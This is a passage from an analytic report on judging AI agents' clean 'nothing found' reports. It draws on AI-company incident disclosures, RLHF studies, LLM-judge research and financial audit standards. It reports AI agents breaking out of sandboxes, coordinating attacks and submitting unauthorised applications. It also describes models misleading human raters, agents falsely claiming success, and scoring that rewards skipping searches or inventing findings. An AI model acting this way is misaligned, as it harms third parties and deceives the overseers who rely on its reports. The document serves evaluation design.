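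More cases that predated the clean report became public later. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) described 20 visa applications submitted through a State Department website during tests, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when they came to light. These cases are also compatible with the September wording, but not with the simpler message many readers probably took from it, that Anthropic had checked everything and found four problems.

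Anthropic has also built tools to block such actions, and in its tests they stopped every reported case. This result has the same weakness as finding the four break-ins again, because it covers only cases Anthropic already knew about.

### METR's part in the investigation

An outside investigator could check the scope of the search and Anthropic's judgments of severity. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. It had already helped, because Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search while collecting transcripts for METR.

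METR published two other documents about Anthropic that autumn, and a reader could mistake either for the result. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report Anthropic wrote in August. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

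The second document, from 5 November, covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work was separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. So neither document can independently confirm that there were only four break-ins.

### Two carefully limited sentences

OpenAI made a similar statement in September. Reuters, citing six independent investigators, had reported that OpenAI's agents had left messages for each other on ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's site. When ITPro asked OpenAI about this, a spokesperson said the company had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face" to date.

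| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | About 481 million transcripts, with the main types listed | None specified |
| State of the search | Finished, with results published on 9 September | Still under way, with a result "to date" |
| Cases that would count | Anything about as severe as the four known break-ins, or worse | Anything that matches the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale |
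| Would message-posting on strangers' websites count? | Probably not | No, since OpenAI already knew of it |

Anthropic said it "found no" other cases, and OpenAI said it had "not identified" any. Both statements would remain true if another serious break-in were discovered the next day, because neither company claimed that nothing else had happened.

OpenAI's sentence is less reassuring, mainly because it sets a much higher threshold for what counts. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages before the Hugging Face attack, and 700 took part in it. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single model, so none comes close in scale, and OpenAI could argue that none matches in severity either. OpenAI could therefore have found several break-ins like Anthropic's and still truthfully made the same statement, though there is no evidence that it did.

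A narrow scope can have the same effect as a high bar. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported that the company had found no model breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a test runs. The search covered only recent internal tests of unreleased models that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling. The break-ins the company had disclosed in July would not have counted, because a partner had built those tests and the models went out through a connection that somebody had left open.

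### The case for reporting early

Anthropic defends the July search by saying it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It found all three within a day of starting, stopped its cybersecurity tests, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published three days later. The larger search was not ready until September. If Anthropic had waited for it, organisations whose passwords had been stolen would not have learned of the theft for another six weeks.

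Early publication can also prompt others to investigate. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it then urged other AI companies to review their own records. Those affected may object to a delay, as the Philadelphia police did when they called the two months it took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable".

In its defence, OpenAI told ITPro that it was first reviewing the cases with the most severe effects on third parties, and that AI developers still lack a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. It is reasonable to review a large backlog in that order, and an interim statement is more useful than none.

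These arguments support limiting the search more strongly than they support describing it vaguely. The need to protect the victims doesn't determine when to publish, because Anthropic could have warned them privately and told the public later. Anthropic did say in July that details might change, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies a stricter rule to AI agents, under which a caveat excuses a gap only if it names the gap. Anthropic could have met that rule and still published on the same date if it had added that an AI agent had helped select the runs and that nobody had yet checked the selection against network logs or another independent record.

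## Human raters who must judge a confident answer in a few minutes

A rater can sometimes reject a clean report from the transcript alone, for example because the agent never opened half of the files. But if the agent did search everything it claims, the rater has to find a problem that the agent missed, so the rater's own detection rate limits how accurate the scores can be.

In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, an agent that caught a third of the defects submitted 867 clean reports, 267 of them wrong. If a rater catches half of the missed defects and raises no false alarms, 18% of the reports the rater approves are still wrong. If the rater catches only a tenth of the missed defects, 29% of the approved reports are wrong, only slightly below the 31% before anyone checked.

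The relevant detection rate is the rater's rate on defects that the agent missed. It is probably lower than the rater's rate on defects in general, because the agent will already have reported many of the obvious ones.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people under time pressure accept a model's wrong answers, to test whether RLHF makes those answers harder to catch. In the usual version of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model on an automatic reward that imitates those ratings.

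The researchers used two models that are small and old by 2026 standards. A version of Llama 2 answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and a version of Deepseek-Coder wrote programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried a general reward, based on which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and a task-specific one, based on people's verdicts on arguments like the model's. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reasonably imitated the human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

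The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, too long to read in full in that time. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

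| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The programming task is the closest to judging a report of "no bugs found". In that task, the evaluators' detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%. In one of the reading set-ups, they did worse than a coin toss. Evaluators approved the models' answers more often, although the answers became hardly more accurate.

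Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540). According to Wen and colleagues, the trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as made-up statistics. Some of the later programs passed every one of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote but failed most of the official ones.

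### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this effect came from faults in the training. They found that the published code cut off the stories so early that the model couldn't have known the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Training under these conditions can teach a model to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

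They then repeated one of the two reading set-ups with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and uncut stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result depended partly on details other than the missing text.

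The programming task had a milder version of the problem, because the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read programs that Wen and colleagues had blamed for misleading the evaluators.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, but they object that this experiment shows little about how often ordinary training does so. That seems right, so the increases in the table are weak evidence about current models. Their objection is weaker against the results of the human study, which they didn't repeat. The evaluators did have the passage, and even before RLHF they accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs. Those rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which may be harder to judge than most.

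### A model that lists possible bugs

If people miss bugs, another model could point some out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. They used the same pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training.

To get code with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's programs and describe each bug. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. A second set of programs contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a rater had already noticed. People usually found the natural bugs easier to spot, as expected given how they were selected.

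Other contractors then reviewed the programs without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and partly to their unfamiliarity with particular code libraries. On natural bugs, contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons.

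The models also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. A critique that made more claims was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They deleted comments more often than they added them. A rater who works this way filters out false alarms well, but is likely to miss whatever the critic missed.

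In the test closest to judging clean reports, researchers took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which involved no code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The gap somewhat overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% comes only from answers CriticGPT had already flagged.

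These tests used short programs rather than projects with many files. By 2026, developers had AI reviewers that could search whole projects and run tests, but these reviewers still missed many known bugs.

### Thirty reviewers and seven vulnerabilities

Human reviewers differ in what they notice, and experience doesn't reliably fix this. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, much like the critics that caught more bugs by making more claims.

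This applies fairly directly to rating an agent's work, because a rater who doubts a report of "no vulnerabilities" has to do the same job. The main difference is that the rater also has the agent's report, which could help by pointing to risky code or hurt by making the rater less suspicious.

Using one person's review as the answer key can make correct findings look wrong. If the reviewer finds three of seven flaws and an agent finds two of the others, the agent appears to have missed three real flaws and raised two false alarms.

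### Problems that seldom turn up

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

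Researchers have since found the same effect among professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies of trained radiologists and airport security officers, and calls the effect stubborn. It matters in medicine because cancers are rare among the people screened. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a North American figure of three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women.

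One cause is habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who nearly always answer "absent" can start giving that answer too quickly. A rater who has approved fifty good reports in a row might likewise approve the fifty-first too quickly.

An "absent" verdict can be more trustworthy when targets are rarer, even if searchers miss a larger share of them. Suppose searchers raise no false alarms. If half of the images contain a target and searchers miss 7% of the targets, about 6.5% of the images they clear contain one. If 1% of the images contain a target and searchers miss 30%, about 0.3% of the cleared images contain one. Airport screeners can therefore be right about almost every bag they clear and still miss nearly a third of the weapons.

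The effect probably carries over only in part. People in Wolfe's task looked for objects in pictures, whereas a rater has to follow an argument or work out what a program does. Ordinary bugs also aren't rare, since a large project almost always has some. The parallel is closer for rare and serious problems. Anthropic's first search for break-ins found six runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. An AI agent did that search and may not share people's habits, but a person checking such transcripts by hand would face a target more than 200 times rarer than Wolfe's rarest.

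Most of the obvious remedies have not worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, which are test images with a known answer, gave no better detection than having every image screened twice. Planted defects may therefore be more useful for measuring how much raters miss than for reducing it.

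### Confident endings

Model judges don't get tired, but they can give too much weight to how confidently an agent describes its work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what he calls false success, in which an agent reports that it completed a task but the system it was working on shows that it didn't.

The main data came from 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations about flights, shop orders and phone problems. A program compared the final state of the database with what the task required, and found 1,730 failures. The agent had claimed success in 616 of them (35.6%).

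Advani gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a balanced sample of conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. No judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Neither checklists nor the full task specification solved the problem. Judges gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to conversations with phrases like "successfully completed", whether or not the agent had succeeded.

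The judges did even worse on a second collection, with a best score of 0.54. In this collection, agents worked in simulated phone apps and wrote no closing message. The judges seemed impressed by long sequences of actions, even when the agent had only read data. Such a judge might also take a long transcript as proof of a thorough search.

Clean reports may be even harder for model judges to assess, because there is no database to check them against. But most of the judges Advani tested were old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

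Advani also trained simple classifiers on the words in the conversations, and these scored 0.83 on tasks not used in training. They could help choose which conversations people should check. But they rely on patterns in how these agents write, and an agent trained against such a classifier could presumably learn to write differently.

A confident ending can satisfy people too. In an example from *GAUGE* (2026), a customer asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a particular style. The agent reported that "Both modifications have been completed successfully", but it had left one pending order unchanged. A human panel still gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. The panel was rating satisfaction, and a customer who doesn't know about the missed order would probably be satisfied. Some model judges score such endings more strictly. In another failed task, GPT-5.4 gave a score of 1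 out of 7 even though the customer ended by thanking the agent.

Confidence is one of several things that can sway a model judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even strong models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews earlier work that found judges mark down expressions of uncertainty. If so, an agent that writes "I found no bugs, but I didn't test the payment code" could score lower than one that writes only "I found no bugs."

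### More time, better tools and better records

Three minutes gave these raters very little time, and few people would trust a security review that took ten. Wen and colleagues themselves relied on readers with no time limit, three to five per question, to settle the correct answers to the reading questions. But more time alone may not be enough for code. Contractors in the CriticGPT experiment typically spent 50 minutes and still caught fewer inserted bugs than the models did.

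Tools help only if the rater uses them on the right inputs. The students could run the programs they were judging, but they still accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones from the model trained with RLHF, partly because those programs passed the simple tests that people tend to write.

Model judges with tools can gather their own evidence, but they may not rely on it. *Grounded but Not Immune* describes two judges that checked the same transfer of data to a new database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false warning, presented as an expert's opinion. It scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. The first judge rejected good work, but the example doesn't show whether false reassurance would be as effective at making a judge accept bad work.

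*AgentJudgeBench* reports that detailed scoring criteria modestly improved model judges' agreement with the reference verdicts, by up to 6.5 percentage points. On difficult tasks without a reference answer, judges of all sizes levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy.

Independent records look more promising. In Advani's customer-service data, false successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the phone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. The phone tasks differed in other ways, so the extra check may not explain the whole gap. For claims about coverage, Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a program-generated list of touched files instead of the transcript.

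Asking raters about a specific kind of flaw can help them check a claim that nothing is wrong. In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code that didn't properly check its input. Some who had missed the flaw found it once the researchers prompted them to look for it. Many still missed it unless the code made it easy to see how someone could attack it.

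## How financial auditors word a report that nothing was found

A company's managers draw up its accounts, and an outside auditor examines them on behalf of people who can't, such as shareholders and banks. Most auditors report that they found nothing seriously wrong, so the profession has detailed rules about how much work they must do before saying this and how they must word it.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules that auditors in many countries follow. It distinguishes two levels of assurance and gives each its own wording.

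### Two wordings for two amounts of work

An auditor compares a company's records with evidence such as contracts, letters from banks and the stock in the warehouse. If the accounts pass, the auditor follows ISA 700 (Revised) (IAASB, 2015) and gives the opinion that they "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. An error is material if it is large enough to affect a reader's decisions. The auditor must add that the audit provides reasonable assurance, which is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee.

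A review is cheaper than an audit and provides only limited assurance. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* (2012), the accountant mainly asks managers questions and checks whether the figures make sense together. For example, if sales rose by a third while spending on materials stayed flat, the accountant would ask why. If nothing seems wrong, the accountant writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the accounts are materially unfair or incomplete.

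The audit opinion is worded positively but implies a negative claim, because accounts are fair in all material respects only if they have no material errors. The review conclusion is only about what the accountant noticed, much like OpenAI's statement that it had "not identified" other attacks on the scale of the one on Hugging Face.

An accountant who never looked at the accounts could truthfully write the review sentence. To prevent this, the IAASB requires enough work to give a "meaningful" level of assurance. The report must also describe that work and say that it is "substantially less" than the work done in an audit. An accountant who suspects a material error must investigate further before reaching a conclusion.

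"Meaningful" is a weak requirement, though. The IAASB explains it as assurance likely to increase users' confidence in the accounts, but a confident tone can also do that. The IAASB doesn't specify what share of errors a review should catch. ISCA, Singapore's institute of chartered accountants, warns that a review's questions and comparisons may not be enough for a complex business such as a bank, which may need an audit.

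Accountants also have set wording for a search they couldn't finish. If evidence is missing for part of the accounts, the accountant must make an exception for that part and explain why. If undetected errors there could be both material and widespread, the accountant must decline to give any conclusion. Most of the OverclaimBench agents that left files unopened neither made an exception for those files nor declined to give a conclusion.

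The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) applies the same two levels to subjects other than past accounts, such as a company's report on its carbon emissions.

### Testing what is listed and what is missing

When a company lists a delivery van among its assets, it claims that the van exists. The auditor starts from the entry in the ledger, the company's record of its transactions, then looks for the van in the car park. Auditors call this testing existence.

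A company also claims that it has left nothing out, which auditors call completeness. This matters especially for debts, because a company that hides a debt looks richer than it is. An auditor can't find a missing debt by picking entries from the ledger, so the search has to start somewhere else.

Suppose a bakery closes its books on 31 December, when it owes money to four suppliers:

| What the bakery owes for | Amount | In the ledger? |
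|---|---|---|
| Flour | €12,000 | Yes |
| Packaging | €5,000 | Yes |
| Electricity | €3,000 | Yes |
| An oven repair on 18 December | €9,000 | No, the invoice is in a drawer |

The auditor first asks to see the invoice for each of the three debts in the ledger. All three are genuine and add up to €20,000, the total stated in the accounts. The test's detection rate for the oven repair is zero, however carefully the auditor repeats it.

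The auditor then gets the bakery's bank statements for January and February and asks what each payment was for. One is €9,000 to an oven company on 20 January. The invoice shows the company did the work in December, so the bakery already owed the money when the year ended. Its debts were €29,000, and if it reported a profit of €30,000 before tax, it really made €21,000.

"No debt is missing from the bakery's ledger" is a negative claim, and the invoice in the drawer disproves it. The auditor can check every debt listed in the ledger, but nobody has a list of the debts that the bakery left out.

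Checking later payments isn't conclusive either. The auditor would miss the repair if the bakery paid for it in March, after the audit ended, or from a bank account the auditor didn't know about. Auditors can also check delivery notes from late December or ask suppliers what they are owed. It makes sense to ask regular suppliers even if the ledger shows no debt to them, since a missing invoice is most likely to come from a company the bakery uses.

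A rater who wants to know whether an agent reviewed every file should also start from the folder and compare its files with the agent's list. Checking only the files on the list can reveal a false entry but not a missing one.

### Cash that did not exist

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 because about €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years, most recently those for 2018. Wirecard claimed to hold the money at two banks in the Philippines, but both said that it was not a customer and that the documents for the accounts were forged. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after announcing the problem.

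Wirecard is a poor example of the difficulty of proving a negative, although people often cite it as proof that a clean audit opinion is worth little. "This account contains €1.9 billion" is a positive claim, and an auditor can check it by asking the bank directly. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that EY had gone three years without getting such confirmation from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums. EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly managed the money.

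EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors and investors. That is a reasonable defence for missing a convincing forgery, but a weaker one against the charge that EY didn't ask the bank. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

When an agent reports that "all tests passed", that is also a positive claim, and a rater can check it by rerunning the tests. A rater who relies on the agent's summary instead makes much the same mistake as an auditor who takes a client's word for its bank balance.

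### How often inspectors find too little evidence

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors review parts of selected audits and record a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A finding, if they believe the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

In 2025 they examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these deficiency rates:

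| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Independent US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Independent US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Independent foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

An audit opinion reads much the same whichever firm signs it, so a reader can't tell from the wording how well that firm's audits do in inspections. Even among the six largest US firms, deficiency rates range from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 34% at BDO (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

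These figures don't show how often audits in general fall short, because inspectors choose most of the audits for their risk and only some at random. They also don't show how often clean opinions are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the accounts may be correct even if the auditor collected too little evidence. Of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms, it counts one that led a company to correct its published accounts, while the rates that Ho and Flook list imply that about 39 were deficient.

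That single correction is reassuring, but it covers only errors that somebody found. The inspectors can fault a clean opinion for weak support without first showing that the accounts are wrong, which makes their approach useful to raters.

The inspectors can miss deficiencies too. If 20% of the Big Four's audits had been deficient in both years, but inspectors caught all the deficient ones in 2024 and only two fifths of them in 2025, the published rate would still have fallen from 20% to 8%.

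George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, thinks some of the Big Four firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings from their inspection reports, but he admits that this is speculation, since the process is secret. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance alone explains the firms' improvement at 1 in 14,000. He notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. The four firms' reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, although the previous year's reports all had the same date.

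Better audits could also explain the drop. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so 8% is less unusual than a comparison with 2024 suggests. The independent US firms with more than 100 listed clients improved by far more percentage points than the Big Four. That makes special treatment for the biggest firms less likely, though inspections could still have become more lenient overall. The published rates can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include the inspectors' detection rate.

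### Do readers notice the difference?

The two levels of assurance are useful only if readers can tell them apart. In *Audit Reports and the Loan Decision* (1983), Johnson, Pany and White asked bankers to consider a loan to a company. An outside accountant's involvement in the company's accounts varied from none to a full audit. More involvement made the bankers trust the accounts more, but it had no significant effect on whether they would lend or at what interest rate.

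Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart's *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2009) tested how readers judge companies' social and environmental reports. Readers found the reports more reliable when an outsider had provided assurance, but the level of assurance alone made no significant difference. They had more confidence in reasonable assurance when a large accounting firm provided it.

Neither experiment shows that readers treated the two levels as equal, by Altman and Bland's argument. Still, a full audit takes far more work than a review, and if the wording conveyed that clearly, a difference in readers' responses should have been easy to detect. The results suggest that some readers mainly notice that a professional has approved the document. A rater may likewise notice that an agent reported no problems and pay little attention to its caveats.

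### What gives the wording its value

Auditors' careful wording would mean little without standards that specify the work behind it. Standards can also limit how long a clean report stays usable. When an American company sells new shares or bonds, its auditor usually writes a comfort letter to the banks managing the sale. The auditor may say in the letter that nothing has come to light to suggest, for example, that the company's long-term debt has risen since its last accounts. Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026) explains that auditors can give this assurance only for a date less than 135 days after the end of the last period they audited or reviewed. In November 2026 the PCAOB proposed replacing that limit with the deadline for the company's next accounts.

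No comparable standard defines how much work an AI agent must do before it writes "no bugs found". A developer can specify this for one task, but another agent may do a different amount of work before writing the same sentence. The sentence also has no expiry date, even though a programmer may change the code the next morning.

Investors can also sue auditors, and regulators can fine them or take away their right to practise. But these threats depend on someone enforcing them. In 2025, the PCAOB imposed $17.6 million in penalties over audit work, more than 98% of it before its chair left in July, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). An AI agent can't pay a fine or lose a licence. Its developer can give false reassurance a low score in training, but only if a rater discovers that it was false.

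Auditors know that an inspector may reopen their work years later. Nobody routinely reopens a sample of agents' code reviews, although METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine an AI company's records if the company lets them.

Inspectors need something to examine, so accountants must keep working papers. For a review, the IAASB requires papers detailed enough for an experienced accountant with no connection to the job to understand what was done, when, and with what results. They must also show who did the work and who checked it.

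If the developer keeps the transcript of an agent's work, it can serve the same purpose as an accountant's working papers. In some ways it is better, because software records each command as the agent runs it, whereas accountants write up their own work. But a transcript may not explain the agent's decisions. An accountant who finds information that conflicts with an important conclusion must record how they dealt with it, while an agent can decide that a suspicious line of code is harmless without writing down why.

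## How raters should score a clean report

An AI agent reviews part of an online shop's software and writes, "I audited the payment module and found no vulnerabilities." The module has 40 files. A rater has to give this report a score, which the developer may use to compare agents or to train this one. The rater could follow any of five rules:

| Rule | Works well when | Fails when | Use so far |
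|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit at face value | The agent is reliable and a mistake costs little | The agent can write the same sentence without searching | The default for graders who see only the final report |
| No credit without proof | The agent can supply a proof, or the rater can check the result directly | Nobody can supply a proof, as with most software | In use for tasks with a checkable result, such as a booking |
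| Credit for the documented search | Software keeps the record and the agent can't alter it | The agent opens every file but reads none carefully | In use among accountants, and in small trials with coding agents |
| Credit adjusted by planted defects | The planted defects resemble real ones | The agent can recognise them | Researchers use them to measure detection rates. The penalty calculated below is a proposal |
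| Credit held back until later evidence | Defects soon come to light | Defects stay hidden for years | Inspectors reopen auditors' old work. For agents it is a proposal |

### How many points a clean report should earn

Giving a clean report full credit instead of no credit can change whether the agent gains anything by searching. The calculation below is a simplified derivation, not a measurement of a real agent.

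Let W be the score for a verified finding and N the score for a clean report. The agent loses c points by searching, for example because the developer deducts points for long runs. As before, p is the chance that the module has a defect and r is the chance that a search finds it.

An agent that skips the search and reports no vulnerabilities earns N. An agent that searches earns W with probability p·r and N otherwise, so after subtracting the cost its average score is

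p·r·W + (1 − p·r)·N − c

This is more than N only if

p·r·(W − N) > c

Suppose one module in ten has a vulnerability and a search finds half of these vulnerabilities, so p = 0.1 and r = 0.5. A verified finding adds 10 points to the score, and searching subtracts 0.4.

| Score for a clean report (N) | Gain from searching, before its cost | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Search |
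| 1 | 0.45 | Search |
| 2 | 0.40 | No difference |
| 3 | 0.35 | Skip |
| 10 (full credit) | 0 | Skip |

If an honest agent gets three points out of ten for finding nothing in a sound module, skipping the search scores slightly better than searching, even though three points may seem modest. An agent that skips the search gets 3 points every time, while one that searches averages 2.95. The agent doesn't need to work this out, because training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely.

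Advani found that agents' rates of false success varied from 13% to 89% between models. The rates were higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after little exploration.

A rater could give clean reports no points, which makes searching worthwhile in this example. But if only one module in 20 had a vulnerability, the gain from searching would be 0.25 points, still less than the 0.4 points a search uses up. Giving no points also penalizes good work, since 95% of the searches in the example end in a clean report and would lose 0.4 points each.

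Refusing credit without proof works better where the rater can check the result. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) describes a system that writes automatic checkers for agents' tasks. Under one of its rules, an attempt that only claims success must fail. If the agent's account conflicts with the final state of the system it worked on, the final state decides. For the payment module, the equivalent check would be a mathematical proof like CompCert's, which few online shops could afford.

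Telling the agent about the scoring may not be enough. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two models on 60 tasks, in 240 runs. Prompts with persuasive wording about incentives had no detectable effect on the agents' verified success (p = 0.62). Changing the agents' resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at almost five times the cost. By Altman and Bland's argument, the lack of a detectable effect from wording doesn't prove that wording never matters. But a developer who wants careful searches should probably put the penalty in the training score, not just mention it in the prompt.

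### Findings have to survive a check

The inequality assumes that the rater awards W only for real findings. If the rater awarded points for every reported vulnerability, the agent could skip the search, invent one and collect 10 points each time. Su makes the more general point that if a bonus depends on the agent's own claim and nobody verifies the outcome, the agent earns the most by claiming success whatever happened.

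Suppose the rater tests a share v of the findings and gives −10 for an invented one. An agent that always invents a finding then averages

10·(1 − v) − 10·v = 10 − 20v

If a clean report earns 3 points, inventing findings scores better than honest work unless the rater tests more than 35% of the findings. If a clean report earns 1 point, the rater has to test about 45%, because honest work earns less. So a rater who lowers the score for a clean report to encourage searching must check more findings. Raters can usually manage the extra checks, and if the findings come with demonstrations, they can rerun them all.

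An agent might still report real but harmless behaviour to avoid a penalty for missing something, as in many of the false alarms on Django patches. The rater can discourage such reports by writing down before the review what counts as a vulnerability, such as one customer being able to see another's card number. Reports of harmless behaviour then earn no points, and claims that fail when the rater tests them lose points.

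If the penalty is too high, the agent may leave out a justified suspicion. The rater can avoid this by giving the agent a separate place to list suspicions it couldn't confirm, where they neither earn nor lose points. A note such as "I couldn't work out what happens if two refunds arrive at once" is useful to a developer even without a demonstration. But listing one suspicion shouldn't protect the agent from a penalty for missing a different vulnerability, or the agent could avoid penalties by adding a vague warning to every report.

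### Credit for a documented search

A rater can also pay for the search itself. Agents seldom describe their searches well unless someone asks. In a pilot study, *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compared ordinary requests for coding work with requests that specified what the agent must report:

| The report included | Ordinary request | Request with a contract | Contract that also required a bundle of evidence |
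|---|---|---|---|
| Commands the agent ran | 7% | 70% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average length in characters | 769 | 1,661 | 2,716 |

Agents did the work equally well with and without the contract, so the ordinary reports hid a lack of evidence rather than a lack of skill. Agents described remaining risks only when the request explicitly required it. The last column comes from only four runs, and longer reports take longer to read. But the pilot suggests that raters who want to know about gaps should explicitly ask for them before the agent starts.

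A record can look complete even when something is missing. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking claims about agent tests, therefore requires enough evidence for each claim and a list, fixed in advance, that makes omissions visible. For the payment module, software could list all 40 files before the agent begins. If the agent then reports on 38, the rater can see that two are missing. If the evidence is incomplete, the method may allow no verdict. Similarly, in Veritas, a checker must mark a requirement as unchecked if the available evidence can't show whether the agent met it.

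#### The evidence contract

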